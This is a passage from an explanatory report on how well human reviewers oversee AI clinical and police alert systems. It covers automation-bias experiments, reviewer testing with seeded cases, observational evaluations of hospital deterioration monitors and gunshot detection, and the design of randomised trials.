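In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into BI-RADS categories, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each. Its first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

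| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Inexperienced readers were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that was too high. Even the very experienced readers, who averaged more than 15 years in practice according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), got fewer than half of the misleading cases right.

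We can roughly estimate d′ from these results. Inexperienced readers departed from a correct suggestion about 20% of the time and reached the right answer despite a wrong one about 20% of the time. If those were all their objections, their d′ was about 0, so they were no more likely to object when the AI was wrong than when it was right. On the same assumption, d′ for the very experienced readers was about 0.8. The true values may be higher, because a reader could have rejected a wrong suggestion and then picked another wrong category.

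The simulated AI was right on 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. Weighted in the same proportions, the inexperienced readers scored about 62% and the very experienced ones about 71%, so adding a human hardly improved on the AI. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview of the research, reports that people reject good advice as well as accept bad advice, and that a human and an AI together rarely do better than the AI alone.

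The experiment did not test readers without the AI, so it cannot show how much of the drop came from the AI and how much from harder images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the figures directly to clinical practice, because the readers used a simulated product. An AI that errs on 30% of mammograms would also be a poor one. With a better system, readers would meet fewer errors but might trust it more and catch a smaller share of those errors.

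In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) sent descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, to 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. For each patient, the clinicians estimated the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. They judged two cases without AI, three with a standard AI model and three with a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The researchers randomly chose which clinicians also saw explanations, which were images showing the features behind the model's prediction.

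Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, and the biased model lowered it by 11.3, almost four times as much. On these figures, a model that behaved like the biased one in a fifth of cases and like the standard one in the rest would leave the clinicians' accuracy almost unchanged.

### Chatbots and trained physicians

Both of these experiments date from 2023 and tested systems that supplied a category or a prediction. Clinicians now also use chatbots built on large language models, which give advice in fluent prose and can answer questions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.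 They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave one group recommendations without errors and inserted errors into three of the six recommendations for the other group.

Physicians who didn't know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence cited and the next steps proposed. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Participants could choose whether to consult the chatbot, and about 70% in each group did, according to NEJM Clinician.

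The trial therefore extends the earlier findings to advice that doctors seek out. It does not show whether doctors with an error-prone chatbot do worse than doctors without one, because both groups had access to ChatGPT.

### Why reviewers miss rare dangers

Most of what a reviewer sees in ordinary work is harmless. When dangerous cases are rare, reviewers miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. This happens partly because people who rarely find anything stop searching sooner, and partly because they seldom gain anything by objecting.

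Signal detection theory makes the second reason exact. A reviewer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes low should call a case dangerous only if the evidence is more typical of danger than of harmlessness by at least this factor:

required factor = [(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence] × [cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss]

If both mistakes are equally bad, the factor is 1 when half of all cases are dangerous and 99 when 1% are. The table shows how this affects a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who weighs both mistakes equally, assuming that the evidence follows a normal curve with the same spread in dangerous and harmless cases. The middle row uses the share of true cases among flags in the invented ward.

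| Share of cases that are dangerous | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases called dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 14% | 54% | 3% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer's eyesight, knowledge and effort are the same in every row. At 1% prevalence, the reviewer misses nine in ten dangerous cases and still makes the fewest mistakes in total. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the required factor at that prevalence falls back to 1 and the reviewer should catch 84% again. But reviewers may not weigh the two errors that way. They hear about false alarms quickly, from the colleague they called for nothing, while they may learn of a miss months later or never.

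A monitor partly solves this problem by concentrating the dangerous patient-days among those it flags. Only 0.2% of the invented ward's unflagged patient-days are dangerous, so anyone who still looks through them has even less reason to expect trouble. Similarly, a more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, which makes it easier for a reviewer to get into the habit of agreeing with it.

Laboratory results can also overstate how well reviewers perform, because researchers fill their test sets with dangerous cases to avoid needing thousands of readings. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) studied how this affects radiologists, using screening mammograms of which half came from women with cancer. In ordinary screening, well under one woman in a hundred has it. The share of cancers that radiologists catch in such a test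 set does not show what share they would catch in their normal work.

### Seeded cases

Airports use threat image projection to measure how often screeners catch threats under normal conditions. Software inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag, and the screener has to report it like any other threat. After the screener responds or fails to, the machine reveals that the threat was artificial. This gives supervisors a catch rate for each screener. Screeners also see threats more often and get feedback on their misses, which ordinary work doesn't provide.

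Seeded cases could also test other reviewers. A hospital could place the records of past patients in a remote nurse's queue, and a chat company could mix old conversations with known outcomes into the flags its reviewers receive. The same method could test people who approve the actions of AI agents. To measure over-reliance, the organisation needs to seed both dangerous cases that reviewers should uphold and false flags that they should reject. If all the seeded cases were dangerous, a reviewer who upheld every flag would get a perfect score.

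If reviewers catch about 80% of seeded dangers, an organisation needs to seed roughly 60 to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points, and almost 250 to estimate it to within 5. The invented ward produces 575 flags. Adding one seeded danger for every 20 flags would give 29, enough to estimate the rate for all reviewers together only to within about 15 points. Comparing individual reviewers would take much longer.

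Seeding has other weaknesses. Reviewers may learn to recognise the stored cases, which would inflate the catch rate. The organisation can only seed dangers it has thought of. On a ward, staff must also intercept a seeded case before anyone leaves a real patient to respond to it, so the method tests the reviewer's judgement but not the bedside response.

### Remedies

The most popular remedy is to show reviewers the AI's reasons so they can spot bad ones. Jabbour and colleagues found little support for this. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of the explanations plainly showed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. *Which explainable AI methods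 in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding highlighted images raised it only to 88.5%, which was not a significant gain.

Newer work on written explanations partly revises that picture. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases with scans. A control group worked alone. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a step-by-step account of the reasoning. The step-by-step account raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with the control group. The gains from the single diagnosis (5.0 points)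 and the list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians find and correct its errors, but their figures on wrong advice only weakly support this. When the step-by-step diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis 30% of the time. They did so 25% to 31% of the time with a single diagnosis, depending on whether the accompanying text was also wrong, and 63% to 80% of the time with a ranked list. GPT-4 was also slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right compared with 15 for the single diagnosis, so the rate for wrong step-by-step advice comes from only four cases. The advantage of the step-by-step format remained in a statistical model that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. It was no longer significant when the researchers kept only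 cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, although this excluded the cases where the format could make the most difference.

So a written explanation can improve decisions overall, but there is no good evidence yet that it protects reviewers against wrong advice. The ranked list result shows that the way advice is presented can make over-reliance worse.

Training is less well supported by evidence than its popularity suggests. All the physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken the 20-hour course, and flawed advice still lowered their scores considerably. The course may have helped, but measuring that would require a comparison group that hadn't taken it.

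Warnings about specific cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, describes a trial in which 72 physicians with AI training could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic-light signal with a numerical rating. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

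The traffic light is in effect a second opinion from other AI systems, so it can help only when those systems don't make the same mistake as the first. Other models may notice errors that researchers plant more easily than errors that a model makes naturally, because different models may be prone to similar natural errors.

The high rate of errors in these trials also favours any remedy that makes people more sceptical. Suppose a warning turns the reluctant reviewer from the earlier table into the balanced one, without improving d′. If half of the AI's outputs are wrong, as in the cases with planted errors, the reviewer's mistakes fall from 26 per 100 outputs to 16. If only 2% are wrong, the reviewer's mistakes rise from 3 per 100 to 16, and nearly all of the 16 are objections to correct outputs. Trials therefore need to test remedies at a realistic error rate and count both missed errors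 and mistaken objections, weighting each by the harm it does.

Another proposal is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the AI's. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* used this design with 50 American physicians, who assessed a video of a patient with chest pain and then received AI advice. Researchers can then count how often advice changes a right answer to a wrong one, and the reverse. But to find out whether recording a judgement first protects reviewers from bad advice, they would need a second group that saw the advice from the start. The

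 approach is also harder to use in monitoring, because reviewers know that the AI has rated any flagged case as dangerous. An organisation could hide this by mixing unflagged cases into the queue, but reviewers would then have more cases to review.

A second reader helps most if the two readers make different mistakes. If each independently accepts a wrong AI output 40% of the time, both will accept it 16% of the time. Two readers who see the same misleading suggestion are unlikely to err independently, and at worst the second catches nothing the first missed. If one reader's objection is enough to flag an output, there will also be more false alarms, so a fair test has to include those and the extra staff time. MASAI, a large randomised trial in Swedish breast screening, used AI to decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

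### Workload, stakes and months of exposure

The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while the clinicians who graded home blood-pressure readings in Kim and colleagues' test of the Sentinel agent took seconds. Reviewers under time pressure may have little chance to check a flag. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify.

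The stakes are also lower than in practice, because misdiagnosing a written case can't hurt a patient or lead to a lawsuit. Real responsibility could make reviewers more careful, or more reluctant to overrule a system whose advice is on record. As in the Sentinel test, participants can't question the patient. According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, most randomised studies of diagnostic support from language models have used fixed written cases or structured tasks, not consultations in progress.

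A randomised trial in working clinics gives some reason to doubt that doctors simply copy AI output. In the trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, some physicians received material from a chatbot before seeing the patient. A classifier did little better than chance at telling their notes from notes written without the chatbot. Wholesale copying would probably have made the notes easier to tell apart, but the classifier might not detect physicians accepting an occasional wrong suggestion, and the trial did not plant errors to test for this.

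Short experiments are least informative about habituation, the loss of scrutiny that may follow months of mostly false alerts. RSNA reports that the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study became faster over just 50 mammograms. They may have been getting used to the software or scrutinising the images less, and we can't tell which from reading times alone.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe studies that would be closer to real work, in which the people responsible for an AI system monitor it for a set period while researchers record which errors they catch. Such studies need specialist staff, their results may not transfer to another workplace, and it is unclear how often to repeat them as the AI and its overseers change. Seeded cases could spread some of this work over ordinary shifts, and comparing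 a reviewer's catch rates in the first and twelfth months would measure habituation directly.

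## Comparisons without randomisation in working systems

Experiments on reviewers end before anyone treats a patient. Once a monitor is live, a hospital can go further and count deaths, cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care. The difficulty is knowing what those counts would have been without the monitor. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the monitor, so the other group supplies the answer. Most hospitals have not run such a trial and rely on one of four comparisons instead:

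| Design | Groups | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Patients treated before the monitor went live, and patients treated later | Nothing else that affects the outcome changed in between |
| Response and no response | Flagged patients whom staff reassessed or treated, and flagged patients whom they did not | Both groups faced the same risk from the moment of the flag |
| Staggered rollout | Hospitals that have the monitor, and hospitals still waiting for it | Without the monitor, outcomes at all the hospitals would have followed the same trend |
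| Above and below the threshold | Patients whose scores just reached the alert threshold, and patients whose scores just missed it | Nothing except the alert changes abruptly at the threshold |

The first two assumptions often fail. The last two are easier to defend, and researchers can partly test them.

### Before and after

RWJBarnabas Health, a hospital group in New Jersey, uses the Epic Deterioration Index, which the simpler NEWS outperformed in the comparison of six scores described earlier. When a patient reaches the highest-risk band, the software alerts the hospital's rapid response team directly. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* describes a study of 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals. Deaths fell from 23.1% before the system was in place to 18.6% afterwards. The share of hospital stays with a call to the rapid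 response team rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

The new system readily explains the rise in team calls, because the software now contacts the team itself, but the fall in deaths is harder to explain. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) credits a combination of staff education, greater clinical awareness, alerts in the patient record and automatic notifications to the team. Because these were introduced together, a before-and-after comparison can't show how much each contributed, or whether education alone would have done as well. The group was also finishing its move to Epic's record system while it introduced the tool, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*. A new record system can change how fully staff document an illness, and so how sick patients appear in the records.

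Patients in the later period were probably also at lower risk. The odds of dying fell by 24% in the raw data but by only 18% after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so about a quarter of the raw improvement seems to come from this difference. The adjustment corrects only for differences that the records capture.

A before-and-after comparison can also mislead when the monitor's own score decides who counts as high-risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 patients reach the threshold before the launch and 231 of them die. After training, nurses record vital signs more often, so the software also flags 200 patients with milder illness, of whom 10 die. The death rate among high-risk patients drops from 23.1% to 20.1%, although nobody has been saved.

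The timing of a monitor's introduction can also mislead. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* analysed 172 alerts that warned English hospital trusts of unusually high mortality for a particular diagnosis or procedure. Average monthly deaths rose in the 12 months before an alert and fell directly afterwards. Some of that fall would have happened without an alert, because an unusually bad run is partly bad luck and tends to be followed by more normal results, an effect called regression to the mean. A hospital that buys a monitor after an exceptionally bad winter can likewise expect some improvement even if the monitor does nothing.

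### Flagged patients with and without a response

A hospital can compare patients flagged in the same year, rather than patients from different years. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison from a South Korean university hospital in 2023. The monitor, DeepCARS, estimates the risk of cardiac arrest from four routine vital signs. A rapid response team could advise the ward about the alerts, but the treating doctors decided whether to act.

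Of 35,627 admissions to general wards, 2,906 triggered an alert. Staff reassessed or treated the patient within 24 hours in 1,409 of these, and the researchers classed the remaining 1,497 as usual care. Cardiac arrests on the ward occurred in 15 admissions with a response (1.06%) and 31 without one (2.07%). After adjustment, the risk was 46% lower with a response. Deaths in hospital were also less common with a response (1.70%) than without one (2.74%).

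However, staff chose which patients to reassess, and the two groups differed. Patients without a response were two years older on average and had higher DeepCARS scores at admission, although they looked slightly less ill on NEWS when the alert came. Many had been admitted outside the rapid response team's hours, which were 7:00 to 18:00 on working days. A patient who deteriorates at night may be less likely to get a response and more likely to have a cardiac arrest, even if the response makes no difference. Park and colleagues had also intended to adjust for patients' other illnesses but could not collect the data.

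They calculated how strong a hidden difference would have to be to explain their result. To remove the whole estimated effect, it would have to be associated with both the response and cardiac arrest by a risk ratio of about 3.1. A risk ratio of about 1.5 for both would be enough to make the result statistically uncertain, and night-time staffing could plausibly have associations that strong.

That calculation does not address another problem: patients can be reassessed only if they do not have a cardiac arrest first. In an invented example, a monitor flags 2,000 patients, of whom 2% will have an arrest whatever staff do. Staff plan to reassess half of the patients 12 hours after the flag. In each half, 20 patients have an arrest, eight of them within the first 12 hours. The eight early arrests in the half awaiting reassessment happen before staff arrive, so a study that groups patients by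 the response they received will count them under "no response".

| | Patients | Arrests | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff planned to respond | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Staff did not plan to respond | 1,000 | 20 | 2.0% |
| Recorded as "response" | 992 | 12 | 1.2% |
| Recorded as "no response" | 1,008 | 28 | 2.8% |

A useless response now appears to cut arrests by more than half. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, because patients in the response group by definition had no arrest before the response.

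Very little of this would be enough to produce the Korean result. If seven of the 31 arrests without a response occurred in patients whom staff were about to reassess, moving those seven to the other group would give both groups an arrest rate of about 1.6%. The survival curves have a related flaw. Park and colleagues measured survival from the response in one group but from the alert in the other, so the dangerous first hours count only against usual care.

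Cardiac arrests and deaths were about ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four hours. Immortal time bias would tend to produce the opposite pattern, because a patient must survive longer to receive a late response. But the whole response group had only 15 arrests and 24 deaths, and long delays may have been more common at night and on weekends.

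A sounder analysis would choose a fixed point, such as four hours after the alert, and leave out anyone who had a cardiac arrest before then. It would group the remaining patients by whether staff had responded by that time and count only later arrests. This would remove the survival problem, but staff would still have chosen which patients to respond to. VUNO, which makes DeepCARS, employs some of the researchers. The researchers registered the study almost a year after it ended. A randomised trial of DeepCARS is under way.

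### Staggered rollout

Kaiser Permanente introduced its Advance Alert Monitor, the system with remote nurses described at the start, in 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and January 2019. For most of that time, some hospitals had the system and others did not yet, so a bad flu season or a better treatment would affect both groups.

Besides screening alerts, the nurses kept following patients after calling the hospital and checked that staff carried out the program's steps. Rapid response nurses were on duty day and night at each active hospital and had no regular patients.

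For hospitals still waiting for the system, Escobar and colleagues used patient records to calculate hourly scores and identify patients who would have triggered an alert. Patients were included in the comparison based on their scores alone, whether or not anyone responded. This avoids the selection by staff and the survival problem in the Korean study. The researchers also found no clinically significant difference in how staff measured vital signs, so it is less likely that closer observation was bringing milder cases over the alert threshold.

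In the 15,487 hospital stays with the program, 15.8% of patients died within 30 days of the alert, compared with 20.4% in the 28,462 stays without it. After the researchers adjusted for patients' characteristics, lasting differences between hospitals and the general trend over time, the risk of death was 16% lower with the program (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). They estimate that the program prevented about three deaths per 1,000 patients admitted to the wards, including those who never triggered an alert.

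Adjusting for time matters a great deal here. Unadjusted mortality was lower after activation at all 19 hospitals, including the last one, where the program had run for only six weeks and covered 71 alerted stays. A general fall in mortality would also produce this pattern, because the earlier period began in August 2015.

A staggered rollout can still mislead if hospitals adopt the monitor just as they improve for other reasons. Kaiser's leaders put the three hospitals with the most expected deaths and other outcomes first, in random order, and scheduled the other 16 by geography and the availability of the implementation teams. Nothing in those criteria suggests they favoured hospitals that were about to improve. But the order of those 16 was not random, and hospitals that were ready sooner may also have been better managed.

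If care had improved throughout the hospitals, mortality should also have fallen among patients who never triggered an alert. It was only 3% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. This is evidence against a general improvement as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out better care aimed at very sick patients, which training could bring about without any software. Admissions to intensive care fell by 6% among patients without alerts, so some practices may have changed for patients the monitor did not flag.

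Staggering the introduction of a tool helps less when there are few hospitals and little overlap. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (2026) covers 164,761 admissions to three smaller Korean hospitals that introduced DeepCARS at different times. None had a rapid response team, and staff saw the alerts but were not required to act on them. After adjustment, cardiac arrests on the wards were 21% lower and deaths in hospital 15% lower with the tool. The study compared all admissions before and after the launch, so it avoids the survival problem in the earlier work.

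However, hospitals with and without the tool overlapped only from 2023 to February 2024, which was too short a period for the researchers to adjust directly for the trend over time. A national disruption of Korean health care in 2024 fell almost entirely in the later period at one hospital. When the researchers matched patients within the same hospital and calendar year, the reduction in deaths remained. The estimated reduction in arrests was similar in size but no longer statistically significant.

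Arrests fell from 1.44 to 1.15 per 1,000 admissions, but arrests that ended in death or serious neurological damage stayed at about 0.9 per 1,000. In the raw figures, the whole reduction came from arrests after which patients recovered well. The later patients were sicker, which may hide a benefit. The researchers, four of whom work for VUNO, suggest that the tool may have prevented the more reversible arrests.

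### Just above and just below the threshold

An alert threshold lets researchers compare similar patients within a single hospital. A patient whose score peaks at 64.9 is about as ill as one whose score peaks at 65.1, but if the threshold is 65, only the second triggers an alert. Researchers call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024), in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, used it at Stanford Hospital, where four medical wards had introduced the Epic Deterioration Index. An alert at a score of 65 asked the patient's nurse and physician to meet and work through a checklist of possible causes. The analysis went as follows:

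1. For each of 9,938 patients, take the highest score during the stay, stopping at the first serious event.
2. Keep the patients whose highest score lies within seven points of the threshold, which left 963.
3. Fit one line to the outcomes of patients below the threshold and another to those above it, giving more weight to patients close to 65.
4. Extend both lines to exactly 65 and measure the gap between them.

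To use invented figures, if the line for scores below 65 reached a 40% risk at 65 and the line for higher scores started there at 30%, the estimated effect of the alert would be a reduction of 10 percentage points. The slopes of the lines account for patients with higher scores being sicker, so the gap at 65 should reflect the alert alone.

The main outcome was an escalation, meaning a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. The alert reduced escalations by an estimated 10.4 percentage points, but the confidence interval ran from 0.8 to 20.1, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. When the researchers added patients more than nine points from the threshold, the interval included zero.

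Gallo and colleagues tested some of their assumptions. Scores did not bunch on either side of 65, as they might have if staff had manipulated them, and patients' age and other illnesses did not change abruptly at that score. They also repeated the analysis on wards where the software had calculated scores without showing them to anyone. The estimate there was a slight increase in escalations at the threshold, but it was not significant. These checks make it unlikely that a peculiarity of the score itself produced the result.

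The choice of outcome is a greater weakness, because the alert may directly change staff decisions to call the rapid response team or transfer patients to intensive care. If the alert has already brought a doctor and nurse together, they may see no need to call another team, even if the patient is no better. An alert could also prompt an early transfer that saves a life, and the study would count that transfer against the alert. At RWJBarnabas, where the same index notified the rapid response team, calls rose by 12 percentage points while deaths fell. Stanford's measure would have counted the extra calls as harm.

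The separate results do not settle whether patients benefited:

| Outcome | Estimated change at the threshold, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| Any of these | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |

The interval for deaths is wide enough to include an important benefit or an important harm. The design also provides little evidence about patients far from the threshold. Staff may recognise the sickest patients without help, and there is little harm to prevent among patients with low scores. The estimate is for the combined effect of the alert, the meeting and the checklist.

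### Gunshot detection

Police use a similar arrangement to detect gunfire outdoors. Microphones pick up sharp noises, software identifies possible gunfire, and the supplier's staff listen to the recordings before police are sent. More than 170 American cities and towns have adopted ShotSpotter, the best-known system, at $65,000 to $90,000 per square mile a year, according to Policing Insight.

The largest evaluation compared areas of Chicago and Kansas City that had the sensors with similar areas that did not. *The impact of gunshot detection technology on gun violence* (Crime and Justice Research Alliance) reports that Chicago officers stopped more often and closer to the reported gunfire after a ShotSpotter alert than after an emergency call. *Gunshot detection technology effect on gun violence in Kansas City, Missouri* (Piza, Hatten and colleagues, 2024) separates process measures, such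 as the collection of bullets and casings, from outcomes, such as shootings. Police collected more of this evidence where the system operated, but the evaluation found no sign that the technology prevented gun violence. In terms of the five links, the system detected gunfire and officers acted on it, but their action did not appear to prevent later shootings.

Prevention may be the wrong test for a system that raises a flag only after someone has fired. Faster help could save people who have been shot, so a fairer study would also measure how many of them survive. The Chicago researchers counted fatal shootings separately and found no reduction, though a modest effect on survival would be hard to detect in such counts.

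Sending officers to more alerts also leaves fewer for other emergencies. Topper and Ferrazares (2024) used the staggered introduction of ShotSpotter across Chicago's police districts to measure this effect. Dispatchers took 23% longer to send officers to emergency calls, officers arrived 13% later, and the probability of an arrest fell by 9%. An evaluation of responses to gunfire alone would have missed these delays. Escobar and colleagues looked for a similar harm among patients without alerts.

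Chicago switched the sensors off in September 2024. The UChicago Justice Project's *Chicago After Shotspotter* reports that emergency response times then improved by an average of 4.2 minutes in the areas that had used them. The supplier, SoundThinking, objects in *Evaluating Gunshot Detection Technology Impact Requires the Right Measures* that this is a descriptive before-and-after comparison and not a rigorous causal evaluation. The company has a commercial interest, but its criticism of the design is correct because staffing or the number of calls could have changed at the same time. Topper and Ferrazares' study is better evidence for the delays because it also included districts that did not yet have the system.

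### When these designs are enough

A before-and-after comparison can show that staff changed what they do if the change is large, follows the launch immediately and has no other likely cause. It is rarely enough to show a modest reduction in deaths. At both RWJBarnabas and Kaiser, adjusting for recorded differences and trends removed between a quarter and a third of the raw reduction. Unrecorded differences could have as large an effect, so reductions of 16% or 18% remain open to doubt. If deaths had halved soon after the launch at each of many hospitals, other explanations would be much less plausible.

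How much evidence is enough also depends on the decision. Kaiser has reasonable grounds to keep its existing program, given the lower mortality and no sign of more deaths among other patients. Another hospital that wants to buy only the software has much weaker grounds, because the Kaiser result comes from the whole program. For a city considering gunshot detection to reduce shootings, a well-matched comparison that finds no reduction can justify spending the money elsewhere, even without a randomised trial.

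A threshold comparison suits a narrower decision, such as whether to raise or lower the cutoff slightly, because it measures the effect on the patients a small change would add or remove. It needs many patients near the cutoff and an outcome that staff can't change just by responding differently to the alert.

Comparing flagged cases with and without a response is not enough to establish a benefit. A larger sample narrows the confidence interval but does not remove the selection and survival problems. An organisation that has yet to introduce its monitor can get stronger evidence at little extra cost by randomising the order in which all its sites receive it. Kaiser did this for only three of its hospitals.

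## Randomised trials of monitoring in hospitals

Randomising who gets the monitor prevents staff from choosing which patients go in each group, and keeps other improvements at the hospital from being mistaken for the monitor's effect. Few monitors have been tested this way. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) searched five databases for studies of AI tools in live use in general adult medicine and found nine, six of them randomised. Four studies reported lower mortality, but only one of them was randomised.

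### What to randomise

A hospital could randomise individual patients, showing staff the alerts for half of them and hiding the rest. This design needs the fewest patients, but the same nurses and doctors treat both groups. A nurse who has seen 50 alerts may learn which signs come before a collapse and act on them in patients whose alerts are hidden. The control patients then benefit too, and the trial underestimates the monitor's effect. Alternatively, staff may neglect patients who have no display, or take the lack of an alert as reassurance. Care in the control group would then be worse than ordinary care, and the trial would overestimate the monitor's effect.

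Trials can limit this mixing by randomising larger units, but every choice has a drawback:

| Unit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Patient | The same staff treat both groups |
| Clinician, care team or shift | A patient passes between staff who see alerts and staff who don't |
| Bed or room | The same staff cover both kinds of room, and patients change rooms |
| Ward | Patients and some staff move between wards |
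| Hospital | There are few hospitals to randomise, and they may differ from the start |

In *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2021) chose to randomise wards because clinicians move around the hospital. On control wards, the software ran silently.

### How many patients a trial needs

For a trial that randomises individual patients and compares two death rates, p₁ and p₂, the usual formula is:

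patients per group = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%. The 0.842 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With these values, a trial needs about 12,150 patients per group to detect a fall in deaths from 4.3% to 3.6%.

Randomising wards raises this number because patients on the same ward share staff, routines and often a type of illness, so each extra patient from a ward adds less information. The intra-cluster correlation measures this similarity. It is the share of all variation in the outcome that comes from differences between wards. The number of patients has to grow by a factor called the design effect:

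design effect = 1 + (patients per ward − 1) × intra-cluster correlation

With 500 patients per ward and a correlation of only 0.005, the design effect is 1 + 499 × 0.005, or about 3.5. The trial now needs about 42,500 patients, or 85 wards, per group. Running it for longer would reduce the number of wards needed, but not below 61 per group, because at this correlation a ward supplies no more information than 200 independent patients would, however many it treats.

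Randomising patients can require a larger trial than randomising wards, however. If staff learn enough from the alerts to give control patients half of the benefit, deaths in the control group fall to 3.95%, and detecting the remaining difference takes about 46,500 patients per group, more than the ward trial needs. The patient-level trial would also underestimate the true effect by half, while the ward trial would estimate it correctly.

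### Stepped-wedge trials

In a stepped-wedge trial, every site starts without the monitor and the sites switch to it one after another in random order. Hospitals often like this design because all of them eventually get the system. With four hospitals, it looks like this:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | Usual care | Monitor | Monitor | Monitor | Monitor |
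| Hospital B | Usual care | Usual care | Monitor | Monitor | Monitor |
| Hospital C | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Monitor | Monitor |
| Hospital D | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Usual care | Monitor |

The 10 usual-care cells come, on average, two periods earlier than the 10 monitor cells, so any general trend looks like an effect of the monitor. Suppose the death rate at all four hospitals falls steadily from 5.0% in period 1 to 4.2% in period 5 for reasons unrelated to the monitor, which has no effect. The rate then averages 4.8% in the usual-care cells and 4.4% in the monitor cells, so the monitor appears to cut deaths by 8%.

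The remedy is to compare hospitals within the same period, usually with a statistical model that includes a separate term for each period. In the example, A and B have the monitor in period 3 and C and D do not, and all four have the same death rate. A strike or a new response team at one hospital can still distort the result. Many of these models also assume that the monitor reaches its full effect at once. If staff take months to learn to use it, hospitals that switched early are still improving when later ones switch. This makes the later hospitals' gains look smaller, so the model can underestimate the benefit.

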